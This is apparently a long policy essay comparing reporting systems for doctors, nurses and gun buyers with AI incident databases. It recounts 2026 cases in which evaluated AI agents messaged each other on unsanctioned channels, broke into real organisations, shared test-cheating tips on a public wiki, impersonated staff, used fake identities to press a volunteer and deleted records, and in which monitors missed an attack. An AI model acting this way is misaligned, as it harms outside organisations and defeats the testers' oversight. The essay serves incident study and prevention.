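Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank in 1986 to stop incompetent doctors from moving to another state and starting again. It opened in 1990. Hospitals must report any restriction of more than 30 days on a doctor's right to practise there if they imposed it over competence or conduct. They must also report when a doctor gives up that right to avoid an investigation. Insurers must report malpractice payments. Hospitals must also search the database when a doctor applies to work there and every two years afterwards.

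The law protects hospitals in return for reporting. Colleagues who review a doctor's work are generally safe from claims for damages if they reasonably believe they are improving care and give the doctor a fair hearing. Anyone who files a report is protected unless they know it is false. A hospital that fails to report can lose its protection for three years.

Before the database opened, the government predicted that hospitals would file about 5,000 reports a year. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found in 2009 that the average had been 650, and that nearly half of hospitals had never reported a doctor. Some may have had nothing to report, but the law is also easy to avoid. A hospital can suspend a doctor for 29 days, or let the doctor leave before it opens an investigation. In malpractice cases, lawyers can arrange a settlement that names only the hospital, so nobody has to report the doctor.

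Sometimes staff do not know that they should report. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined five hospitals for military veterans and found that they had reported only one of the nine practitioners they should have reported to the Data Bank. Officials at one hospital had not realised that reporting was their job. Another practitioner resigned to avoid losing his privileges, and his hospital told nobody. Two years later a different hospital in the same city took action against him for the same reason.

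Charles Cullen's case shows what can happen when there is no duty to report. Cullen, a nurse, worked at nine hospitals and a nursing home in New Jersey and Pennsylvania between the late 1980s and 2003. He killed patients with drugs such as digoxin, a heart medicine, and pleaded guilty to 29 murders. Several employers had suspected him of serious misconduct. At St Luke's Hospital in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, staff found a hidden collection of used drug vials in 2002. The hospital let Cullen resign and agreed to give him a neutral reference. A few months later Somerset Medical Center in New Jersey hired him, and he killed more patients there.

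The Data Bank would not have helped Somerset, because hospitals had to report actions against doctors and dentists but could choose whether to report nurses, and Cullen still held a valid nursing licence. His former employers also had a reason to keep quiet, since an employer may be sued by the nurse for passing on a suspicion it cannot prove but rarely faces any consequences for confirming only the dates of employment.

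Since 2005, New Jersey law has required health care employers to report serious misconduct to the state, and to answer truthfully when another health care employer asks about a former employee. It protects those who do so in good faith. Somerset could have used such a law to get an answer from an earlier employer in New Jersey, but the law would not have bound St Luke's, which was across the state border.

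Legal protection shifts some of the risk from the hospital to the person it reports. Doctors complain that colleagues can use a review to get rid of a rival or a critic, and every hospital where a reported doctor applies will see the report in the Data Bank. The doctor can add a statement and dispute the report, but the government decides only whether the hospital had to report the action and described it accurately, not whether the action was right.

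### The missing record before Sutherland Springs

On 5 November 2017, Devin Kelley shot and killed 26 people, including an unborn child, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. He had bought his guns from licensed dealers, who checked him against the FBI's background-check system and found nothing to stop the sales. In 2012, while Kelley was in the Air Force, a court-martial had convicted him of assaulting his wife and stepson. The conviction barred him from buying guns, but the Air Force never reported it to the FBI.

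Matching would have been simple. Military rules required the Air Force to send Kelley's fingerprints and then the outcome of his case. The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in 2018 that the Air Force had missed four chances to send the fingerprints and two to send the outcome, and blamed poor training and supervision, among other things.

This failure was common. The inspector general had checked 2,502 convictions of service members from 2015 and 2016, and found that the armed forces had not sent fingerprints in 24% of cases and had not sent the final outcome in 31%. His office had reported larger gaps in 1997. Staff who failed to send a record were unlikely to notice any consequences, because a dealer who gets no warning has no reason to ask the Air Force about a missing record.

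Survivors and the families of the dead sued. A federal judge found the government 60% responsible for the harm, and the Justice Department agreed in 2023 to pay $144.5 million. Congress passed the Fix NICS Act in 2018. The act requires federal agencies to certify twice a year whether they are submitting their records to the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS). If an agency falls short, its political appointees can lose their bonuses.

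The Constitution limits Congress's power to give orders to state officials, so Congress has to persuade states to submit records to the federal background check system for gun buyers. After a student with a disqualifying mental health record killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, Congress offered grants to states that improved their submissions. The Government Accountability Office found that the number of mental health records available to the system rose from about 126,000 in 2004 to 1.2 million in 2011, but that 12 states accounted for most of the increase.

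The system also wrongly blocks some buyers, often because they share a name and birth date with someone who has a conviction. They can appeal, then ask the FBI to keep their details in a Voluntary Appeal File. The FBI gives them a personal number to use for later purchases, so they are not blocked again over the same mistaken match. First Advantage kept no such record for Richard Williams.

### Which incentives worked

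Reciprocity has worked well for Cifas because its members, such as banks, both file fraud cases and use the cases that others file. The hospitals that employed Cullen also needed each other's warnings, because they all hired nurses from elsewhere, but they couldn't withhold warnings from a hospital that gave none. A hospital also risked a lawsuit each time it gave a warning, and might never get anything in return. Even at Cifas, reciprocity only gives firms a reason to file enough cases to remain members, which may be fewer than they should file.

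Mandatory reporting produced the best coverage, but only when somebody checked compliance. NFI auditors check whether each body sent its data. For years the Air Force had a duty to report but no effective check, and roughly a quarter of the fingerprints from across the armed forces were missing. Checking also requires an independent list of what an organisation should have sent. The Defense Department's inspector general could count the missing records because courts-martial leave a list of convictions. Nobody has a list of doctors who resigned just before their hospital would have investigated them, so the Data Bank's gaps are much harder to measure.

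Protection from lawsuits removes one deterrent to reporting but gives organisations little incentive to report. The Data Bank combined this protection with a duty to report, yet hospitals filed only about an eighth of the reports that the government had expected. The forecast may have been too high, but the missed cases at the veterans' hospitals suggest that under-reporting also contributed to the shortfall. The unemployment hub neither required states to share data nor made sharing a condition of benefiting from the hub, and its coverage was worst in some of the most important states.

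These comparisons are rough, because the databases cover different kinds of misconduct and nobody assigned the incentives at random. They also give little evidence about false accusations, since none of the arrangements has a published error rate that can be fairly compared. The likely harm from an error depends heavily on what happens after a match. An investigator checks an NFI match and may resolve it with one letter. A Cifas marker or a Data Bank report already contains an organisation's conclusion about a person, and others may act on it for years. A database that collects whole files can therefore have high coverage without accusing most of the people in them, but it has to hold data on millions of innocent people.

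## How similar AI failures came to light one organisation at a time in 2026

When AI developers test a model as an agent, they save a full transcript of each run, including the agent's instructions, written reasoning and actions. Failures recorded in these transcripts can go unread for months. In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that agents in security tests had attacked real companies and people. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

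### The incidents in order

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent a team of three to OpenAI's offices for six days in total to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages from 8 July. About 700 joined the attack, which began on 11 July. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the software scored their test.

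Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its monitors, which were not running during the tests, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI excluded those earlier events and the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

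Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own security tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all such tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and Claude got into a real organisation's systems. In the most serious case, it reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

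The July search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out the set of runs that contained it, much as a blocking rule that is too narrow leaves out records that should be compared. Anthropic's staff found these runs, which had internet access, in August while assembling transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

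All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, which sets up security tests for several large developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from a misconfigured test and exploited a real website, as OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August. Meta also blamed an Irregular misconfiguration for an incident with its models, according to the personal blog onyxdigital.

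Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all these later disclosures to the issue that Anthropic had already made public, and traces it to a single test scenario. Irregular's staff had invented a company name for the target without realising that it matched a real domain, and models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the real site. But Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular could fix a single faulty scenario by withdrawing it, but if the connection was open in several, every test in that environment would need checking.

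Meanwhile, on 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its own tests, which had begun three days earlier. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. An OpenAI model took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that those 17 occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

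In September an earlier case at OpenAI became public. Its agents had spent about two months using a nearly dormant German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests, making more than 15,000 edits. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, did not say when it had learned of the incident, and argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such behaviour.

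Outside researchers found more incidents by searching the public records of a Portuguese web archive and a website-scanning service. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report that on 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack it. The researchers told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the requests.

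In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of these also involved American government websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but it did not name the organisations publicly, partly because they had asked it not to. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude also affected any of the agencies that Cable and colleagues named.

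The Trajectory Labs tests that reached Epoch AI's website took place the same month. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* lists three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff but reached no private data. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all published accounts of agents attacking real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had also set out rules for outside testers, including no internet access by default. But those rules cover unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and Trajectory had told Epoch AI that it was using publicly available models, so the rules may not have applied even if one of them was Claude.

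Anthropic had urged other developers to search their tests as it had done. AISI began auditing its past tests, and Irregular reviewed its logs. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it arranges outside tests, rather than to search old transcripts. Volunteers have done some of the searching for other developers' models. Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, keeps a list called *Incident Investigations*, which includes a case in which MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get around website restrictions.

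The delay between an event and its discovery varied from days to months:

| Event | When it happened | First party known to have noticed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaches an organisation in an Irregular test | January | Anthropic | August |
| Earliest of the three incidents reported in July | April | Anthropic | 24 July |
| OpenAI's agents use the German wiki | About two months, including June | The wiki's moderators | By June |
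| Agents flood a Department of Education site | 17 June | Outside researchers | By 25 September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | By 13 July |
| Agents act outside AISI's test | 25–28 July | AISI | 28 July |

In the two cases where somebody noticed within days, the victim or the tester had security monitoring that caught the activity.

### Whether this was linkage blindness

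These events look like the Yorkshire Ripper files again, with similar cases in different hands and nobody connecting them. To call that linkage blindness, one has to accept four premises:

1. The incidents were alike enough that knowing about one would have helped somebody find or prevent another.
2. Different organisations held records of them.
3. At least one organisation knew about its own incident early enough to help another.
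4. It did not pass on what it knew.

The incidents were useful clues to one another, although they had different immediate causes. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, Claude used a connection that people had left open by mistake, and AISI had allowed access deliberately. The news site ComplexDiscovery warns against treating such cases as repeats of one escape, and whether they count as the same failure depends on how broadly one defines it. But a report can help even if the recipient's failure turns out to be different. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure that agents under test could reach real companies without the developer noticing. Although the disclosure didn't mention Irregular's misconfiguration, this was enough for Anthropic to check the right files and find three incidents within a day.

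Different organisations also held records, but the argument is weakest here because nobody had read the important ones. Anthropic had the transcript of the January incident for about seven months, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew what was in it. Egger's detectives knew about the murder in their own city but missed the matching one elsewhere, whereas Anthropic did not know about its own incident and so could not compare it with anyone else's. A shared database of incident reports would have contained nothing about it.

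Anthropic acknowledged in August that its monitoring had missed outside tests most of all, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. The three incidents found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, and sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. A random check of 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% check would have had a 47% chance. Irregular likewise reports that incidents were rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its logs were also full of attacks that the tests were supposed to produce, so an attack on a real company did not stand out.

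For the first five months of 2026, probably nobody knew about these incidents in time to help. The general danger was known, since METR had documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, as The Decoder reported in late July. After May, one organisation knew something that another could have used for a few short periods. Hugging Face had cut off OpenAI's agents eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic had identified its three incidents a day before AISI started its test.

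Once organisations noticed an incident, they usually told others fairly quickly. Anthropic informed Irregular three days after finding the incidents, with a weekend in between, and Irregular informed OpenAI two days later. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its model's part in the July test. The German wiki is the clear exception. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it refused to answer, according to Nolan. If the employees' account is right, people at OpenAI had already seen the resemblance and the company did not disclose it. In that case, better matching would not have helped, because the failure was closer to St Luke's giving Cullen a neutral reference than to linkage blindness.

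The activity on government websites fits Egger's term better. Its traces had been public since May and June, but they were split between a web archive and a scanning service, and nobody put them together until September. Cable and colleagues used methods that resemble those of police analysts. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai", which served as a rough identifier, and nearly all of those requests matched one question in a public test of web research. For a smaller set of requests to Canada's national archives, the researchers pointed to behavioural evidence, in the form of similar tactics and timing, but did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI.

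The Irregular incidents took months to come to light because nobody had detected them, and the silence about the wiki was probably deliberate. Linkage blindness explains the government websites case and perhaps some days of delay in late July.

### What a shared database could have revealed

Even if every organisation had filed what it knew on the day it learned it, starting in January, and all the others had read the entries, the database would probably have held nothing on any of these incidents until about June.

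The wiki's moderators might have filed the first useful entry, reporting thousands of strange edits from accounts, about half of which had names referring to OpenAI. Other developers would have learned that agents under test were writing to public websites, and might have checked their own. But the moderators, who are volunteers on an old programming wiki, would have had to know that such a database existed and recognise the edits as an AI incident rather than ordinary spam.

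The next opportunity was on 13 July, when Hugging Face could have reported an intrusion by AI agents, perhaps without knowing whose they were. If that report had prompted Anthropic to search, it would have found its incidents up to about eight days earlier, though the search would still have missed the one from January.

The best chance of preventing harm came on Friday 24 July, when Anthropic identified its three incidents. One of them involved Mythos 5, which AISI began testing with open internet access the next day. Anthropic's report lists Irregular and the three affected organisations as the parties it notified on the Monday. AISI could have learned from an entry filed on the Friday that the model had recently attacked real systems.

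A warning might well not have changed AISI's plans. OpenAI's disclosure had been public for four days, and AISI still went ahead. AISI later admitted that it had not reconsidered its position on internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. A warning about a model on its own list would have been harder to dismiss than news about another company's agents, but it would have carried a misleading explanation. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. AISI's staff might reasonably have replied that they had opened their connection deliberately, so a misconfiguration at Irregular did not apply to them.

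By September Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that Claude had been biased towards believing that the real internet was simulated, and reckless in pursuing its task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. That finding would have been directly relevant to AISI, but it came six weeks too late. Anthropic also added to its account that one of the other models had deleted records. Anyone using an entry from July would have needed to know that the stated cause and the description of the harm had both changed.

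Irregular did much of what an incident database would have done for the tests it built. It had tested models for several developers, so a warning from one customer led it to related incidents at others, and OpenAI heard within two days. A database that recorded which company built each test environment could have alerted all of Irregular's customers at once, but this would have helped them only a little and outsiders more. Irregular held back its own account until the affected customers had published theirs, so anyone trying to count the incidents had to compare several companies' statements, as onyxdigital did. It concluded that several of the disclosures described substantially the same engineering failure.

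Anthropic noticing the first incident in January would have helped most, because Irregular could then have closed the open connection before the April incident and those that followed. The two companies already worked together, so a phone call would have been enough to pass on the warning. But a person or some software would first have had to read the transcript.

A shared database could still have helped with that, by giving organisations a reason to search their own files and showing them what to look for. A single disclosure from OpenAI had this effect on Anthropic. Other developers can copy the method of Anthropic's larger search without showing anyone their transcripts. They would look for public web addresses in tests that should have none, then review the matches. They would need to be careful about leaving the review to a model. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on its main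 incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the systems it was attacking as simulated.

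## When two AI failures count as the same

Police link crimes that were committed by the same person. Two attacks by Peter Sutcliffe belonged together, however different they looked. AI failures have no such person behind them, so anyone linking them must first decide what makes two failures the same. The obvious candidate is a shared model, since one model can cause failures at hundreds of companies.

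### The model as the offender

The argument for treating a model like an offender has three steps:

1. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds.
2. Copies with the same weights have the same dispositions, so they tend to act alike in similar circumstances.
3. An incident at one deployer is therefore evidence about every other deployer of that version.

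The premise about weights is true by definition. It makes the case stronger for models than for people, because a burglar may learn from each burglary, while a model's weights stay fixed until somebody changes them.

The premise about dispositions is plausible if a disposition means only a tendency. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes causes in the system from causes in the context. System factors, such as training data, stay the same wherever people use the agent, and can cause whole classes of incidents. For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Two complaints about this could have had the same cause even if the users had asked about different things.

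The paper offers a framework but does not measure how often copies of a model fail in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's July test gives some idea, since Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only about a fifth of its runs.

What one incident implies for other deployers depends on their circumstances. Suppose the agent in the invented case deletes live data once in every 1,000 times that it hits an error while it has access to a working password. If the clinics' agent is in that position 200 times a year, the chance of at least one deletion that year is 18%. If the clinics' software firm removes the password, the agent can't delete the data that way, even though the model is the same.

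The main objection to the analogy is that deployers give the same model different instructions, tools and permissions, which can matter more than the weights. In May 2025 somebody changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI's chatbot receives with every conversation. Grok then began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa when users asked about other things. A company running the same weights with its own instructions would have had little reason to expect the same behaviour.

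Models also change without notice and can start behaving differently under the same name. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. For example, complaints about "GPT-4o" from before and after the April update may concern different faults.

Derived models make it even harder to tell whether two failures involve the same model. Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning made models forget things they had memorised, and in which small edits to a model worsened its results on several standard tests. A derived model may therefore keep its parent's fault, lose it or acquire a new one. Nobody can say exactly how much retraining makes it a different model.

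A shared model may be too common to support a link between two incidents. Suppose one model is involved in 30% of incidents with coding agents. If one incident involves that model, an unrelated coding-agent incident has a 30% chance of involving it too. Even if true repeats always involved the same model, agreement on this field would add only log2(1/0.3), or 1.7 points of match weight.

Given these objections, an incident at one deployer gives others using the same version of the model good reason to check whether they have created the same circumstances, but does not show that they will have the same failure. Unlike detectives, investigators can test the link by putting a copy of the model in the other deployer's circumstances many times and counting how often it fails. To make such tests possible, Ezell and colleagues want reports to include the exact version and settings such as the temperature,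 which controls how random the outputs are.

### Four grounds for a link

A shared model is only one reason to link two incidents. There are at least three others, and each is useful to different people:

| Ground | What has to match | Who can act on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Same model or lineage | The model version, or a common ancestor | The developer and everyone who deploys the model |
| Same mechanism | The steps by which things went wrong | Anyone whose system could go wrong in that way |
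| Same outside component or supplier | A tool, test environment or service from a third party | The supplier and its other customers |
| Same kind of harm | What happened to the victims | Mainly regulators and people who help victims |

The second incident is a repeat failure only if its mechanism matches that of the first. A shared model or supplier can also justify linking the incidents as the same failure, but only if it helped cause both.

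Shared harm is the weakest ground for counting two failures as the same. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives the example of accidents involving the same model of vehicle with automated driving. In one the vehicle braked unexpectedly on a highway, and in another it misidentified a stop sign. Fixing the braking would not have fixed the sign recognition, but Ezell and colleagues point out that a classification without enough detail could give both accidents the same harm, physical injury, and even the same technical cause.

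Matching on harm can also miss true repeats, because the same mechanism can cause very different amounts of damage. If an engineer had cut the connection before the retailer lost anything, the near miss would still have been the best available warning for the clinics. The AI Incident Database's definition of a variant requires substantially similar harms, so an editor who applied it strictly might not connect a near miss with a disaster. Harm is still useful for finding incidents to compare and for counting how many people a kind of product has hurt.

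### Numbering events, flaws and types of flaw

Cybersecurity specialists list individual flaws separately from the kinds of mistake behind them. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which partly inspired the AI Incident Database, assigns numbers to flaws in particular products. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) assigns numbers to types of weakness, each of which may cause flaws in many companies' products.

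CWE's guidance illustrates the difference with an imaginary product. Versions 10.1 to 10.6 let a stranger read sensitive data by altering part of a request to the server. That flaw would get its own CVE number. The underlying weakness is that the software doesn't check whether people may see the records they ask for. This weakness has a CWE number that applies to any product that shares it. The guidance also warns against confusing a programming mistake, such as "missing authentication", with what an attacker achieves by exploiting it, such as "gain privileges".

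Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the basic test for whether two flaws are the same is whether somebody could fix one without fixing the other. If several products are vulnerable because they contain the same code, they share one CVE number. If products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, each gets its own number if there is a safe way to use that other product. Otherwise, one number covers them all.

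These tests are harder to apply to models, because a programmer cannot remove a disposition by replacing a few lines of code. When an update made its model flatter users, OpenAI suspected that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. Retraining to remove one tendency may alter others, so it is often unclear whether two faults can be fixed separately.

The AI Incident Database adapted the distinction between a danger and an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed recording "issues", alleged harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has detected, separately from incidents. The database had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at checkpoints for Palestinians. None described a known misidentification, so the editors had not recorded an incident. Under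 the proposal, they could keep the reports as an issue. If the system then misidentified somebody, that would be an incident, and each later one by the same system would be a variant of it.

An issue resembles a CVE entry, since both can warn people before anyone is harmed. But a variant is much narrower than a CWE entry, because it must involve the same AI system. If two different systems fail by the same mechanism, editors can only label the incidents "related". That label also covers incidents that share only an actor or a lawsuit, so someone searching for common causes would have to read each pair.

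The database hosts labels for technical causes, called the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy. When *Lessons for Editors* appeared, only 188 of more than 750 incidents had these labels. The labels can also be very broad. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot whose offensive remarks about minorities were labelled "distributional bias". Another developer could not tell from that label whether the problem came from, say, the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

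CWE arranges more than 900 weaknesses in four levels, from broad to narrow. According to its glossary, "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption" is on the second-broadest level because it applies to any type of resource. CWE's guidance is to use the two narrowest levels where possible. A list of AI failure types would need similar advice. "Agent exceeds its authority" would link too many incidents to be much use, while "agent deletes a bicycle shop's order table" would probably link none. "Agent clears an error by deleting live data it should not have been able to reach" is specific enough to suggest a fix and broad enough to cover the clinics.

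Even a good list would not guarantee accurate links. According to CWE's 2024 guidance, the industry was still not matching vulnerabilities to weaknesses accurately at scale. Software flaws are usually easier to examine than a model's behaviour, so AI failures may be harder to match.

### Four hard cases

The grounds often disagree, as four pairs of incidents show:

| Incidents | Model | Mechanism | Supplier | Harm |
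|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model deletes data at two deployers | Same | Same | Same model developer | Similar |
| Two developers' models attack real targets from one evaluator's misconfigured test | Different | Same open connection; behaviour may differ | Same evaluator | Similar |
| A fault returns after an update | Same lineage | Unknown until somebody investigates | Usually irrelevant | Similar |
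| Agents escape through a software flaw; other agents have a connection by mistake | Different | Different way out; behaviour may overlap | Different | Similar |

The deletions at the retailer and the clinics are a repeat failure, but it is less clear whose failure it is. One way to decide is to apply the CVE rule about unsafe use. If a deployer can use the model safely by keeping live passwords away from it, each software firm has its own flaw of the same type. If the model deletes live data despite every reasonable precaution, the flaw is the developer's. Both may still need to act, since the developer can make the behaviour rarer and the deployers can limit the damage.

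The two cases would no longer count as the same failure if the clinics' firm had mistakenly told its agent to reset all tables every night. The model and the harm would still match the retailer's case, but the agent would have followed its instructions, so retraining the model to handle errors better would not have saved the appointments.

Models from different developers attacked real systems during Irregular's tests, so these incidents shared a supplier. The variant definition fits them poorly because the models were different, although an editor could argue that the shared test environment was part of the system. The supplier link gave Irregular's customers a reason to check their other tests, but it did not explain why each model went on to attack a real target. A developer that blamed only the open connection could have overlooked a fault in its own model. One incident can therefore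 have several causes, each with its own links to other incidents.

A fault that returns after an update has at least three possible explanations. The original fix may have been incomplete, the update may have undone it, or a new cause may be producing the same symptom. Even for an incomplete fix, the simplest of these cases, the CVE rules let the number's issuer decide whether to treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. For AI, the safest approach is to open a new incident with a provisional link to the old one, because reopening the old record would hide the fact that the fix had not lasted. If the new record also lists which version contained the fix and which version failed again, the developer's change log may show which explanation is right.

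The last pair, OpenAI's escaped agents and Claude in Irregular's tests, is the hardest to classify. The incidents match if the failure type is "test environment lets agents out", but their fixes have little in common. What the agents did once they were connected may be more similar, since both groups attacked real organisations while working on a test, though apparently for different reasons. "Related incident" is the better label unless an investigation finds a closer match.

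Cases like this are easier to handle if the record separates how an agent got access from what it did with that access. An analyst could then link two incidents that match on only one of these. For example, the Mythos 5 incident in Irregular's test and the ones at the AI Security Institute differ in how the model got its connection, but involve the same model acting against real targets.

### The fields that each ground needs

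To make these comparisons, an analyst needs details that public reports usually leave out. Ezell and colleagues list what agent incident reports should contain and what companies should keep for investigators. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that covers some of the same information. For the four grounds, the most important fields are:

| Field | Ground | Who can supply it | Sidhu and colleagues' form for initial and follow-up reports |
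|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Model | Developer; deployer, if the developer tells it | Required |
| Parent model and later training | Lineage | Whoever trained each version | No separate field |
| System instructions | Mechanism | Whoever wrote them, usually the deployer or developer | No separate field |
| Tools and permissions | Mechanism | Deployer; users, for their own accounts | Optional description of autonomy and connected tools |
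| Logs of inputs, reasoning and actions | Mechanism | Deployer and developer, often in separate parts | Description of behaviour only |
| Outside suppliers | Supplier | Whoever hired them or installed their product | No separate field |
| Who suffered harm, and how | Harm | Victims and deployer | Required |

The template is therefore best at recording the model version and the harm, though harm is the weakest ground for counting two failures as the same. It also covers suspected causes, but the choices are broad, such as "model issue" and "deployment context". It links successive reports of one incident through a shared number, but has no field for naming a different incident that looks similar, so a reporter who noticed a repeat would have to mention it in a general description.

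Adding a field for suppliers would be simple. It should accept several names, because an agent may depend on one company for its model, another for its browser and a third for its hosting. Cybersecurity also has a rule for notifying suppliers of flaws. When a company that issues CVE numbers learns of a flaw in another issuer's component, the CVE Program requires it to notify that issuer and let it assign the number first.

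System instructions and logs are harder to obtain because they may contain trade secrets or personal data. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted extracts in the report and keeping the full versions for investigators. A redacted log can still show the order of the agent's actions, which analysts most need when comparing mechanisms. The agent's written reasoning also helps, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. The commands the agent ran are better evidence of what happened.

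Companies also have to keep the logs long enough. According to the same paper, in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some customers, it normally kept nothing. In the invented case the deletions were 19 days apart, so under a 30-day rule an investigator would have had 11 days to compare both logs before the retailer's disappeared. Reporting an incident should therefore prevent its logs from being deleted, even if nobody has linked it to another incident yet.

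A deployer may not know which model version it was using, and a developer may not know whose product its model was in. Sidhu and colleagues searched the public safety frameworks of 11 developers for "downstream attribution", or ways of tracing a model's effects in other companies' products. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly mentioned it. NVIDIA watermarks the content its models generate, which would be little help in tracing the deletion of a database to a model.

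### One incident or many

Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and the answer can change the totals enormously. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports a search of the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts among American users, or failed to discourage them. The search found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described two harms, but the 2025 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025, because some summarised many conversations. An analyst who counted entries would report a sixfold increase, and one who counted harms would report an increase of at least 5,000-fold, but neither would know from the count how many different faults the chatbots had.

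Giving every harmful conversation its own entry would overwhelm the editors, which is one reason McGregor and colleagues proposed variants. But a single entry can hide differences between victims. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors* describes the tension between recording the scandal as one event and recording the harm to each family as a separate incident. Atherton and McGregor let editors record both a broad campaign and an individual event within it, as long as the event has its own evidence and is useful to find separately.

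The same compromise would work for repeat failures. A database can give an event its own record if it has a distinct date, place or victim, and link that record to a separate one for the failure type. Thousands of nearly identical conversations can share one record with an estimated count. The retailer and the clinics would then appear as two incidents of one failure type. Regulators could count incidents to assess the damage, and engineers could count failure types to decide what to fix.

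If an editor is unsure whether two events are the same, it is usually safer to record them separately, because a link is easy to add later. The numbering should also let editors change their minds. McGregor and colleagues proposed identifiers that combine the database's name, the incident number and a variant number, so the retailer's deletion might be AIID:2000 and the clinics' AIID:2000.1. Databases in different countries could then refer to one another's records without confusion. But the clinics' number would depend on a judgement about the cause. If the clinics' firm later found that its agent had been following a faulty instruction, the database would have to renumber the incident or keep a misleading number. Giving each event a permanent number and storing the links separately would avoid this.

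## How well AI incident reports can be linked today

Software is good at finding which known incident a news article describes. It makes many more mistakes when deciding whether two reports describe the same event, and nobody appears to have measured how well it can link separate incidents with the same cause.

### Finding the right incident

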